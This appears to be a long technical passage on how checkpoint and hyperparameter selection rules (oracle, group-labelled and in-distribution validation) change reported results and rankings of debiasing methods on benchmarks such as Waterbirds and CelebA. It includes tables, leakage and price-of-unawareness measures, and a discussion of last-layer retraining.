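According to *BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026), earlier debiasing papers chose their final model by its accuracy on a test set made up entirely of conflicting examples, and on some datasets they reported only that accuracy. For their main results, Seo and colleagues instead choose the checkpoint with the best in-distribution validation accuracy. They also report results under the older rule, and give aligned and conflicting accuracy under both rules.

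Their hardest setting has no conflicting training examples at all, as when every cow in the training images stands on grass. Their method, BiasEdit, uses a vision-language model to list what is in each image, looks for the attribute most closely tied to each class, and has an image editor create conflicting examples. It relies on these pretrained models, and on discarding the keyword that names the class, to separate the class from the spurious feature. SelecMix, one of the baselines, makes new training images by blending existing ones.

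These are the results on Dogs & Cats, where the spurious feature is fur colour:

| Method | Conflicting, best in-distribution checkpoint | Aligned, same checkpoint | Conflicting, best conflicting checkpoint | Aligned, same checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20.0% | 97.3% | 25.8% | 93.5% |
| LfF | 30.4% | 83.5% | 54.4% | 59.8% |
| SelecMix | 32.4% | 72.3% | 81.0% | 29.0% |
| BiasEdit | 59.0% | 96.9% | 69.0% | 94.4% |

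SelecMix beats BiasEdit by 12 points in the third column and would be the obvious choice from that column alone, but its 29.0% accuracy on aligned images is far worse than guessing between two classes. At that checkpoint, SelecMix seems to have learned to answer the opposite of what fur colour suggests, much like the methods that inverted answer frequencies on VQA-CP. It does the same on Waterbirds, with 83.7% on conflicting images and 27.9% on aligned ones. Reporting results under two selection rules would not have revealed this without the aligned accuracy.

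The best conflicting checkpoint is chosen on the test set, so luck inflates its score a little. The learning rates were also fixed in advance for each dataset, so the comparison covers the choice of checkpoint but not of settings.

#### A validation set between the two extremes

The second column doesn't have to use data from the test distribution. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) tested eight methods on intensive-care records and chest X-rays from several hospitals and regions. They selected every model twice, once on the training domains and once on a separate validation domain that only partly resembles the test domain.

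One of their experiments adds an artificial feature to the patient records, a copy of the outcome with some of its values flipped. In the version with the strongest correlation, the flip rate is 0%, 10% or 20% in the training domains, 50% in the validation domain and 90% in the test domain. The feature is therefore helpful in training but misleading in the test. In validation it is useless, even if a model inverts it, so selection there favours models that ignore it.

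Clark and colleagues wanted this sort of development set for their language tasks. It represents a developer who has a little data from conditions closer to those the model will run in. The developer can still learn from it which feature is unreliable, but not the direction in which the correlation will change.

### The gap as a measure of leakage

With both results in hand, a reader can subtract one from the other. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, treat the difference as a measure of how much information may have leaked from the test data:

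leakage = test accuracy with oracle selection − test accuracy with in-distribution selection

They suggest evaluating each trained model on several test domains, because it is harder to find one combination of settings that suits them all. They tested this on two large datasets with six domains each, DomainNet (clip art, sketches, photographs and so on) and NICO++ (photographs in different surroundings). They trained on three domains and tested on the other three. They used the oracle to pick either the best settings for each test domain separately or one combination for two or three of them together.

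| Test domains | In-distribution accuracy | Leakage, one at a time | Leakage, three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 39.94% | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clip art, infographics, paintings | 41.64% | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 74.28% | 1.26 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim light | 76.71% | 0.49 | 0.10 |

No single choice for all domains can beat the best separate choice for each, so leakage could not have gone up. The finding is the size of the drop, which ranges from about a third to four fifths.

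All of these gaps are tiny compared with those on the coloured digits, where the same formula gives leakage in the reversed domain of 20 points for ERM and 55 for IRM. Readers can mostly ignore the selection rule when the gap is half a point, but at 55 points the rule matters more than anything else in the paper.

"Leakage" is a slightly misleading name for what the formula measures. Yu and colleagues let the oracle pick the highest test accuracy directly, so part of the gap is due to luck. The rest measures how much useful information the test data contained, so it estimates how much such data would help a developer who could collect them. The gap is also small if every candidate relies on the spurious feature, because the oracle then has nothing better to choose, so a small gap doesn't prove that a method is robust.

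In debiasing, testing on several spurious features would be the equivalent of testing on several domains. A researcher could tune on birds with unusual backgrounds, then test the same model on images in which another cue is also misleading. Utama and colleagues' tests on four inference datasets besides HANS served a similar purpose.

### What a results table could look like

The following table applies these practices to a hypothetical comparison on Waterbirds, with invented accuracies. The researcher holds out a random fifth of the training set, 959 images, about 48 of them conflicting. Each method is trained with 20 random combinations of settings, and both selection rules choose from the same 20 final checkpoints.

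| Method | Selection data and score | Group labels used | Conflicting examples | Search budget | Aligned accuracy | Conflicting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 959 held-out training images, average accuracy | 0 | 48 | 20 runs, last epoch | 98% | 62% |
| New method | same | 0 | 48 | 20 runs, last epoch | 97% | 65% |
| ERM | official validation set, worst-group accuracy | 1,199 | 599 | same 20 runs | 97% | 70% |
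| New method | same | 1,199 | 599 | same 20 runs | 94% | 86% |

Here the new method beats ERM on conflicting images by 3 points without group labels and by 16 points with 1,199 of them. The abstract of such a paper should include both results. Methods should be compared within each pair of rows, because comparing the last row with the first would give a gain of 24 points, 8 of which ERM also gets from better validation data.

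It would be useful to add two rows, one selecting each method by worst-group accuracy on the same 959 images and the other by the Align-Conflict score of Lee and colleagues. Either would separate the benefit of group labels from the benefit of having more conflicting examples, and the Align-Conflict score is less noisy when one group has only a handful of images. If there is room, accuracy for each of the four groups is more informative than two pooled figures.

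The results table should include a column for the search budget because it affects the two kinds of result differently. Trying more candidates usually leads to a better model under oracle selection, but under in-distribution selection on biased data it may only lead to a model that exploits the spurious feature more efficiently.

### Objections

If a paper reports both results, readers will remember the higher one. Its authors can put that number in the abstract, and later papers can copy it without saying which kind of validation produced it. This has happened with Colored MNIST. Zhang and colleagues point out that the customary experiments used the test environment for selection, and that most of the gains disappeared once DomainBed stopped doing so. Leaderboards also tend to have room for only one number, so Yu and colleagues use in-distribution selection for theirs, although they don't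 claim that it is the only right way to select a model.

Still, dropping the oracle column would not help much, because most debiasing papers already report only the oracle result, which is higher. Adding the in-distribution column gives their readers the lower result too. It would make sense to put the in-distribution result first and treat it as the main result for any method promoted as needing no group labels. Yu and colleagues similarly argue that selection by worst-group accuracy should count as oracle selection, at least for methods that claim to need no group information.

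A more serious problem is that the in-distribution results may still depend on knowledge of the test set. Whoever chooses which values to search may know from earlier papers which ones do well on it. Yu and colleagues note that this is possible even under the strict DomainBed protocol, where a researcher can narrow the ranges in advance. Settings can also differ between datasets for reasons that a reader cannot check. Zhao and colleagues use a balance factor of 1.6 and a confidence threshold of 0.5 for coloured digits, but 1.0 and 0.9 for birds and faces. They link the threshold to the number of classes and the difficulty of the task, and on coloured digits their method works well over a wide range of both settings, but their last-epoch results still depend on these choices.

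Pretrained weights can also carry information about the test data, which no selection rule can remove. On Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects in four visual styles, Yu and colleagues compared two ways of using a network pretrained on labelled photographs. Training only its last layer on the task gave an average test accuracy of 67.9%, while training the whole network gave 65.5%. This drop suggests that much of the test accuracy came from the pretraining data.

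So the in-distribution result is better read as an upper limit on what an uninformed developer could expect. How far it is from the truth probably depends on the dataset. On the coloured digits, all nine methods in DomainBed scored between 10.0% and 10.5% in the reversed domain, even though the people who set the search ranges knew exactly which feature was spurious. Good settings in the search range are of little use if the selection rule picks bad ones. The leak matters more when researchers fix a setting at a value that earlier papers found on the test set, because there is then no selection step to go wrong. Authors can reduce the problem by stating where each range and default came from, and by changing ranges only for reasons visible in training. Yu and colleagues changed the range for one method, MMD, because its training loss would not fall with the original range.

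Oracle results are not a reliable upper limit. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn that these results can be too low as well as too high, because a cap on queries also limits the number of settings tried. In their experiments, ERM on Office-Home scored 67.5% with training-domain validation and 67.1% with the oracle. IRM on VLCS, a collection of four photo datasets, scored 78.1% with training-domain validation and 77.1% with the oracle. The ban on early stopping may contribute to the lower oracle scores, because it applied only to the oracle.

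Small validation sets have the same effect. In *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, the oracle for HANS is a random sample of 1,000 sentence pairs, so an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. SCILL with the IRM penalty scored 69.1% with in-distribution selection and 68.7% with the oracle, a difference well within the noise. The WOODS dataset for recognising emotions in conversation has only 19 validation examples in its rarest domain. On that dataset, ERM reached a worst-domain test accuracy of 56.3% when selected by worst-domain performance and 57.7% when selected by average performance.

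An oracle result therefore depends on the search and on how much test-like data it used. If the oracle result is only slightly above the in-distribution result, the method may be unable to do much better, or the search may have been too small to find better settings. Readers can use the columns for search budget and number of conflicting examples to judge which is more likely.

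## Whether the selection rule changes which methods look better

Group-labelled validation preserves the ranking of methods only if it helps them all about equally. On the coloured digits in DomainBed, the gains were so uneven that IRM went from matching ERM to far outperforming it. But that dataset is extreme, and the averages from Lee and colleagues do not show the differences between methods. Studies that apply both selection rules to the same candidate models on the standard benchmarks provide better evidence.

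### What ERM gains from group labels

Papers usually present the value of a debiasing method as its lead over ERM, so it matters a lot how ERM's settings were chosen. Tsirigotis and colleagues compiled these worst-group accuracies from earlier papers:

| Method | Group labels in validation, as compiled | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| ERM | yes | 86.7% | 77.8% |
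| JTT | yes | 86.0% | 81.1% |

JTT leads the first ERM row by 13 points on Waterbirds and 34 on CelebA. It trails the second ERM row by one point on Waterbirds and leads it by only 3 on CelebA. Taken at face value, the table shows that most of JTT's advantage came from validation labels that ERM did not get.

The original papers don't support that reading. The figures of 72.6% and 47.2% come from Liu and colleagues, who chose the settings and stopping epoch of every method they trained, including ERM, by worst-group validation accuracy. So both ERM rows relied on group labels. The JTT row comes from the same paper, whose current version gives 86.7% on Waterbirds. Tsirigotis and colleagues credit the higher ERM figures to *Boosting Worst-Group Accuracy Without Group Annotations* (Bardenhagen, Tifrea and Yang, 2021).

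A larger search probably explains much of the difference. For ERM, Liu and colleagues tried three pairs of learning rate and weight penalty, with a fixed batch size. For JTT, they combined each of the same three pairs with several values of T and λ. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations for each method, and their ERM reached 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, close to the higher figures in the table. On CelebA, both groups ended up with the same learning rate and batch size for ERM, but Youbi Idrissi and colleagues chose a weight penalty a thousand times as strong, a combination that Liu and colleagues did not try. The implementations also differ, so the penalty may not account for the whole 32-point gap.

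With 50 combinations each, JTT leads ERM by 0.1 points on Waterbirds and trails it by 4 on CelebA. JTT's advantage disappears mainly because ERM got a better search, not because ERM gained access to labels. A small search can also hurt one method more than another. Among the five best combinations on Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy ranges from 79.4% to 85.6%, while JTT's ranges only from 83.7% to 85.6%.

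The same mislabelling appears in newer papers. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) marks both ERM and JTT as using no group labels in training or validation, but its Waterbirds and CelebA figures for them exactly match those of Liu and colleagues. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) lists JTT among methods that do not rely on group annotations, and copies baseline results from the original papers where it can. A new method that uses no group labels at all is then compared with a JTT score that depended on them, so it looks worse than it should.

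Giving every method identical settings would not make the comparison fair either. Sagawa and colleagues trained ERM and Group DRO on Waterbirds in three ways, with these worst-group accuracies:

| Training | ERM | Group DRO | Lead of Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default weight penalty, to convergence | 60.0% | 76.9% | 16.9 |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 63.3 |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 79.3 |

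A strong penalty or early stopping prevents a model from fitting every training example. ERM then sacrifices accuracy on the rare groups, since they add little to the average loss, while Group DRO cannot. Comparing the best result in each column gives Group DRO a lead of 26 points, a third of its lead in the last row. Each method needs its own settings, so some selection rule is unavoidable.

### Simple balancing under both rules

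Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also ran the comparison that the compiled table only appears to make. They selected seven methods by worst-group validation accuracy and then again by average validation accuracy. Four of the seven do nothing except balance the training data:

- SUBG discards training examples until every group is as small as the smallest one. On Waterbirds this leaves 224 of the 4,795 images.
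- RWG keeps all the data but samples rare groups more often, so that the groups are equally common in an average batch.
- SUBY and RWY do the same with classes instead of groups, so they need no group labels in training.

The table gives worst-group test accuracy averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. The last column follows from the published drops.

| Method | Group labels in training | Selected by worst-group accuracy | Drop | Selected by average accuracy |
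|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | yes | 80.5% | 14.9 | 65.6% |
| SUBG | yes | 78.8% | 10.4 | 68.4% |
| RWG | yes | 78.4% | 17.2 | 61.2% |
| RWY | no | 76.2% | 13.1 | 63.1% |
| JTT | no | 74.1% | 19.7 | 54.4% |
| ERM | no | 73.5% | 15.6 | 57.9% |
| SUBY | no | 69.6% | 24.4 | 45.2% |

Simple balancing performed about as well as the specialised methods. RWY beat JTT by 2 points with two fewer settings to tune, and SUBG came within 2 points of Group DRO. On most datasets, there was no significant difference among the methods that use group labels in training, or among those that don't. The exceptions were MultiNLI, where Group DRO did better than the other methods that use group labels, and CivilComments, where SUBY did worse than the other methods that don't.

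Without group labels in validation, every method loses between 10 and 24 points. No method moves by more than one place in the ranking, but SUBG overtakes Group DRO, RWY overtakes RWG, and ERM overtakes JTT. These swaps are less certain than they look. JTT's original lead over ERM was only 0.6 points, which isn't meaningful when JTT's CelebA result alone has a standard deviation of 7.7 points over five runs. JTT's position changes more relative to RWY, which it trails by 2 points with group labels and almost 9 without them.

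Group labels matter more for selection than for training here. All four methods that used them only for selection scored higher than all three that used them only for training. Even SUBY, the weakest method, gets 69.6% when group labels are used for selection, while SUBG gets 68.4% when they aren't. An author who mixed the two columns could therefore make almost any method look better than any other.

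The number of settings can't fully explain why some methods lose more than others. More settings give a bad selection rule more chances to go wrong, and JTT, with six, loses more than ERM, with four. But SUBY also has four and loses the most. SUBG is perhaps more informative. It makes the groups equal in size, so the background no longer predicts the label in the training data, and no choice of learning rate or weight penalty can bring the correlation back. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues restricted the choice to models with a weak weight penalty and no early stopping, SUBG lost only 1.5 points, while the others lost between 6.5 and 12.

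The true drops may be larger than these because, if the average on Waterbirds was unweighted, the balanced validation set still gave conflicting examples half the weight.

### JTT, LfF and CVaR DRO

Liu and colleagues tuned a third method under both rules alongside JTT and LfF. CVaR DRO minimises the average loss over the fraction α of training examples with the highest loss, on the theory that this fraction will contain the rare groups. Like the other two, it needs no group labels in training. Worst-group test accuracy was:

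| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| LfF | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

CVaR DRO and LfF swap places on both datasets when the selection rule changes. On CelebA, CVaR DRO leads LfF by 12 points when tuned for average accuracy and trails it by 13 when tuned for worst-group accuracy, a much bigger reversal than any in the previous table. JTT comes first in all four columns, but on Waterbirds its lead over CVaR DRO is half a point under one rule and 11 points under the other. The paper has no ERM model tuned for average accuracy, so we can't tell from the table whether any of the three would still have beaten ordinary training.

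Liu and colleagues found that tuning for average accuracy typically selected a weaker weight penalty and longer training. Their search may have excluded even worse settings for JTT. On Waterbirds they tried 40, 50 and 60 epochs for T, the range where JTT works well. Worst-group accuracy drops outside that range, and a developer without group labels would not know which values to search. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues searched the same three values.

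JTT often works with a much smaller labelled validation set. Tuned on a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, only 119 images, it reached 86.9%. With a twentieth, it fell to 76.0%. (The paper's caption attributes this drop to CelebA, but the figures show it on Waterbirds.) On CelebA, it reached 82.2% even with a twentieth of the set, or 993 portraits. A twentieth of the Waterbirds set would contain about seven waterbirds on land, so one bird changes that group's accuracy by 14 points, and another random sample might have given a different result. At 76.0%, JTT would trail LfF tuned on the full set, but Liu and colleagues shrank the set only for JTT, and LfF's accuracy might have fallen just as much with a smaller one.

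### The price of unawareness

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues turned a method's dependence on group labels into a score. They train a model with every combination of settings in a search and compute

price of unawareness = (best test worst-group accuracy of any combination) / (test worst-group accuracy of the combination with the highest average validation accuracy)

A price of 1 means selecting by average accuracy found the best available model. A price of 1.5 means the best model was 50% better than the selected one.

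Tuning on biased validation data hurts debiasing methods when it favours settings that switch debiasing off, or ends training during a temporary dip in average accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues say the dip occurs because a network usually learns the easy spurious feature first and must partly unlearn it before it can classify examples that conflict with it well. They stopped each run once validation accuracy had not improved by more than 0.1 percentage points within five epochs, so a longer dip would end training too soon.

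Their own method, Targeted Augmentations for Bias mitigation (TAB), avoids a search over debiasing settings:

1. Train an ordinary model and record the loss on each training example at every epoch.
2. Within each class, split the examples into two clusters by their loss histories. Conflicting examples tend to keep a high loss for longer, so they should be more common in the smaller cluster.
3. Repeat randomly chosen examples from the smaller cluster until it is as large as the other one.
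4. Train a new model from scratch on the result.

On Waterbirds, the smaller clusters contained only 41% of the conflicting examples, but repeating them raised the conflicting share of the training data from 5% to 66%. On CelebA, the share rose from 0.8% to just 9%.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The "best available" column is the selected model's accuracy multiplied by the ratio of best available to selected accuracy, so it is approximate.

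| Method | Settings searched | Selected on average accuracy | Price | Best available | Mean over all settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | learning rate, weight penalty | 44.9% | 1.03 | 46% | 27.2% |
| LfF | preference for easy examples | 51.1% | 1.32 | 68% | 51.7% |
| JTT | T, λ | 44.5% | 1.36 | 60% | 49.6% |
| MaskTune | masking threshold | 35.7% | 1.53 | 54% | 46.8% |
| TAB | none | 55.9% | 1.00 | 56% | 55.9% |

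When settings are selected on average accuracy, JTT does no better than ERM and MaskTune does 9 points worse. When every method gets its best settings, JTT beats ERM by about 14 points and MaskTune beats it by about 8. TAB ranks first under average-accuracy selection but falls behind LfF and JTT under the best settings. Both rankings are valid. On this evidence, a developer without group labels should prefer TAB, while one with enough labels to find good settings should prefer LfF.

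The last column suggests that, for some methods, selecting settings by average accuracy was worse than picking them at random. JTT's expected result with random settings is 49.6%, 5 points more than with the selected ones, and for MaskTune the difference is 11 points. ERM's selected settings, however, beat its mean by almost 18 points. ERM differs from these methods partly because its mean includes poor learning rates and weight penalties, whereas the debiasing methods reused the values already selected for ERM.

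On CelebA, the ratio of a method's score with its best settings to its score with settings selected on average accuracy is 1.01 for ERM, 1.07 for MaskTune, 1.25 for JTT and 1.68 for LfF. LfF and TAB tie at 40.0% when selected on average accuracy, but LfF would reach about 67% with its best settings. The ratio depends on the dataset as well as the method, since MaskTune's is the highest on Waterbirds but close to 1 on CelebA. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues list MaskTune among the methods that need no group labels in validation, but its Waterbirds result shows that such a method can still depend heavily on a setting that labels would help to choose.

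#### Limits of the score

The ratio's numerator uses test results. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues chose this because a small validation set may contain few or no examples of the rarest group, and because it ensures that the ratio is at least 1. But the best of several test results is partly luck, and no developer could select a model that way. The ratio is therefore an upper limit on what group labels would have added within the search. It also exaggerates differences between low scores. LfF's highest ratio, 5.26, comes from a task of telling odd from even coloured digits, where its selected model had a worst-group accuracy of 3%.

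TAB scores 1 by construction, because a search with only one candidate always selects the best one. A method that did nothing would get the same score. TAB also depends on biased validation data in ways that the score doesn't measure. Its learning rate and weight penalty come from the ERM search, and training of its final model stops based on average validation accuracy.

The CelebA experiments used 15% of the training set, about 24,400 portraits, to save computing time. Only around 200 of these show blond men, compared with 1,387 in the full set, so the low CelebA scores are not comparable with those in other papers.

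JTT probably performed worse because it inherited ERM's general settings. In the search by Liu and colleagues, ERM did best on Waterbirds with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight penalty of 0.0001, while JTT did best with a learning rate a hundred times smaller and a penalty ten thousand times larger. This may help explain why JTT's best available result is about 60% here but 86.7% in their search, although the networks also differ in size.

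The choice of checkpoint matters for ERM as well. ERM's price of unawareness on Waterbirds is 1.03, or little more than a point, but Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found an average loss of 15.6 points for ERM across their four datasets. Their worst-group rule could pick any epoch from 50 runs, whereas the price of unawareness is calculated from models that were already stopped according to average accuracy. ERM's gain from group labels depends on how many different models there are to choose from.

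The Waterbirds results are more trustworthy because Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues weighted each validation image by its group's share of the training set. This kept the balanced validation set from favouring models that ignore the background. Their measurement is still more precise than a developer's would be, because it uses 599 images in which the bird and background conflict.

### Other comparisons under both rules

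Changing the selection rule doesn't always change the rankings. *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (2023) introduces BAM, which resembles JTT but deliberately exaggerates the bias of the first model. The paper tunes both methods by worst-group validation accuracy and again by a rule without group labels, which picks the model whose accuracy differs least between classes. BAM beats JTT under both rules. The two methods work in similar ways, so they may well depend on validation group labels to a similar degree. Compared with the other methods, BAM does best under both rules on every dataset except CelebA, where one method beats it with group labels and a different one beats it slightly without them.

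*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) tests selection rules between these two. It selects models by a weighted mean of average accuracy and worst-group accuracy, where the weight p on worst-group accuracy is also the fraction of minority validation examples with group labels. All the methods improved on Waterbirds and CelebA as p increased. The paper's own method, BR-DRO, protects only against groups that a simple rule can describe. At p = 0, where models are selected by average accuracy alone, BR-DRO did better than earlier methods but worse than it did with full worst-group selection. Both papers introduce one of the methods they compare, so their authors had more reason to tune that method well than to tune its rivals.

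More recent papers tend to apply one selection rule to all methods. *Sebra* (2025) gives every method a small labelled validation set for tuning, whether or not the method uses labels for the spurious features in training. Delzer and Bender always keep the spurious correlation in the validation data and vary the source of the group labels, using either the true labels or ones inferred by clustering explanations of the model's predictions. Neither design can show whether the other rule would have produced a different winner. The 2026 experiments by Seo and colleagues can show this, at least for the choice of checkpoint. In those experiments, the order of BiasEdit and SelecMix on conflicting images of dogs and cats reversed when the rule changed.

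### Benchmarks that disagree under the same rule

Apart from the selection rule, the choice of benchmark can also change the rankings. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, examined published results for 22 debiasing methods and found that the best methods often differ between benchmarks. Worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and CelebA are only mildly correlated across methods. The correlation is negative between Waterbirds and NICO++, and the best method on Waterbirds is the second worst on NICO++.

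In their own experiments, Bell and colleagues selected every model by worst-group validation accuracy, so differences in the rule cannot explain why some benchmarks still disagreed. They suggest that the benchmarks measure different things, and propose a score for how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious feature:

K = log [ P(labels of the worst test group | reweighted model) / P(labels of the worst test group | ERM model) ]

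The reweighted model is the same network trained with more weight on small groups. A high K means that discouraging use of the spurious feature helps the worst group a lot. K is 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.15 for MultiNLI and −0.47 for NICO++, where reweighting does not help at all. The paper argues that a valid benchmark should agree most with benchmarks that have a similar K. Waterbirds does well on this test, while MultiNLI fails it.

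In the results of Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, Group DRO's lead over SUBG under worst-group selection came entirely from MultiNLI, where it scored 9 points higher. Without that dataset, SUBG would lead by 82.2% to 81.3% under the same rule. Dropping one questionable benchmark therefore reverses the ranking of the two methods, just as changing the selection rule does. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues had already suspected that MultiNLI was unusual, because negation words help with only a small part of the data.

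Isolating the effect of the selection rule requires holding the dataset and candidate models fixed, as Liu and colleagues did for LfF and CVaR DRO. On Waterbirds, the effect of the rule can easily exceed the differences between methods. Bell and colleagues found a standard deviation of 5.3 points across methods when all used worst-group selection. Liu and colleagues found that changing the rule changed results by 14 points for CVaR DRO, 24 for JTT and 34 for LfF.

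## How many conflicting examples are needed, and whether to train on them

Liu and colleagues tuned all three methods on the Waterbirds validation set, which has 599 conflicting images, while the training set has 240. Most debiasing papers use the validation images only to measure accuracy. But a researcher who has 599 labelled conflicting images could also train on them. If simple training on these images nearly removes the failure, a more complicated method that only tunes on them should have to beat that result.

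### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tried this with a method called deep feature reweighting (DFR). They think of a network as having two parts. All the layers except the last turn an image into a list of numbers, called features. The last layer is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. DFR changes only these weights:

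1. Train the whole network with ERM on the training set, without group labels.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, and throw the last one away.
3. Take a subset of the validation set in which all groups are the same size, by keeping the whole of the smallest group and a random sample of each of the others. This gives 4 × 133 = 532 images on Waterbirds and 4 × 182 = 728 on CelebA, where the smallest group is blond men.
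4. Fit a new last layer to this subset by logistic regression. There are more features than images, so a penalty on the size of the weights pushes many of them to zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random subsets and average the weights.

The only setting to tune is the penalty strength. Kirichenko and colleagues chose it by splitting the validation set in half, then refitted the last layer on the full set.

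The background doesn't predict the label in the balanced subset, so the new last layer should give it little weight. This helps only if the frozen features describe the bird well. To check whether they do, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with no conflicting images. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% on the same birds against a plain grey background. A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%. The first network had learned to recognise birds almost as well as the second, but its last layer relied too much on the background.

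These networks had already learned general visual features from ImageNet, a large photo collection. The researchers also trained networks from scratch on images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Retraining the last layer still raised this to a high level when the harder picture was another digit or an item of clothing. It worked less well for photographs of cars and trucks, so it can't always make up for a lack of conflicting examples in earlier training.

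On the standard benchmarks, the results were:

| | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

DFR reduces the gap between average and worst-group accuracy from 23 points to about 1 on Waterbirds, and from 48 points to 3 on CelebA. It also lowers average accuracy by about 4 points on each.

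Refitting the last layer works better on balanced images that the network has not seen before. Jo and colleagues list results for refitting on balanced *training* images, which reaches 90.2% on the worst group of Waterbirds and 80.7% on that of CelebA. Refitting on validation images works almost 8 points better on CelebA, even though the validation set has only 182 blond men and the training set has 1,387. This is probably because the network already fits its training images, including the rare ones, so they no longer reveal the last layer's errors.

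### Tuning compared with training

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that anyone with group-labelled data should use it to find a better model "instead of just tuning the hyper-parameters". The next table compares the two uses. Correct-n-Contrast (CnC) is a two-stage method like JTT, but its second model learns similar representations for images of the same class that probably differ in the spurious feature. Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA) uses the labelled validation images to estimate group labels for the training set, then trains with those estimates.

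| Method | Use of validation group labels | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | tuning | 85.5% | 79.7% |
| JTT | tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| CnC | tuning | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| SSA | tuning and training | 89.0% | 89.8% |
| DFR | tuning and training | 92.9% | 88.3% |

The ERM row comes from the larger search by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, and the other rows come from the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues. DFR gains 7 points on Waterbirds and 9 on CelebA over this better-tuned ERM, compared with 18 and 41 in the previous table. Small differences between rows mean little because the rows come from papers with different search budgets.

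On Waterbirds, DFR scores more than 4 points higher than the best method that uses the validation data only for tuning. On CelebA, CnC, which only tunes on that data, is half a point ahead of DFR and a point behind SSA. The results probably differ because of how many rare examples each training set already has. On Waterbirds, training on the validation images more than triples the number of waterbirds on land. On CelebA, it would add only 182 blond men to the 1,387 already in the training set, so a method that can find those 1,387 without group labels has less to gain from the extra images.

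A comparison within one method avoids some of these problems. Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2025), in *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning*, introduce a method called GERNE, which computes two gradients at each training step. One comes from a batch with the usual share of conflicting examples and the other from a batch with a larger share. The update then goes beyond the second gradient, away from the first:

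g = g(less biased) + β · [g(less biased) − g(biased)]

With β = 0, this is training on the less biased batch. A larger β has the same effect, on average, as making the conflicting examples even more common.

Asaad and colleagues ran GERNE on CelebA in several ways. In one experiment, they trained on the 162,770 training images without group labels and used the labelled validation set only for tuning. In two others, they ignored the training set and trained on validation images alone:

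| Images used for training | Data used for tuning | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| training set, without group labels | validation set | 86.28% |
| two thirds of the validation set, with group labels | the other third | 88.63% |
| whole validation set, with group labels | test set | 90.97% |

The second row is an average over nine runs, with each third of the validation set used in turn as tuning data. For this method on this dataset, training on about 13,000 labelled portraits gave a better result than training on more than twelve times as many unlabelled ones and using the labels only for tuning.

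The third row is 2.3 points above the second, but some of that gain probably comes from extra training data rather than from tuning on the test set. The model in the third row also trained on all 182 blond men, while those in the second row trained on about 121. Asaad and colleagues present the 90.97% as the best that training on the validation set alone could achieve, so 88.63% is the fairer figure to compare with other methods. They compare it with 86.30% for DFR, a result from an earlier benchmark. Kirichenko and colleagues report 88.3% for DFR, which would make the two methods practically equal.

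If a new method tunes on the official Waterbirds validation set and scores 88%, readers should be told that DFR gets about 93% by refitting one layer on the same images. Tuning and training do use the validation set differently. Even the search by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues could draw only 14 bits from it, while DFR fits a weight for every feature. A method that gets nearly the same accuracy from 14 bits arguably relies less on the validation set. Its settings might also carry over to a new dataset, whereas DFR needs new labelled examples each time. Papers that claim this advantage should show that the settings do carry over, and DFR is still relevant to someone who already has the labelled images.

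### How precisely a few examples measure accuracy

Both uses become unreliable when conflicting examples are scarce. If a model's true accuracy on a group is p and the validation set has n examples from that group, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

√(p · (1 − p) / n)

The table gives this error in percentage points:

| Examples in the group | True accuracy 50% | True accuracy 80% | True accuracy 90% |
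|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 | 12.6 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| 133 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 2.6 |

The last row corresponds to waterbirds on land in the official validation set. Halving the error takes four times as many examples.

Suppose a researcher must choose between two models whose true accuracies on the group are 80% and 85%. If the models' errors are independent, the researcher will pick the better one about 61% of the time with 10 examples, 75% with 50 and 86% with 133, breaking ties at random. In practice the choice is somewhat easier, because both models are tested on the same images and tend to fail on the same difficult ones.

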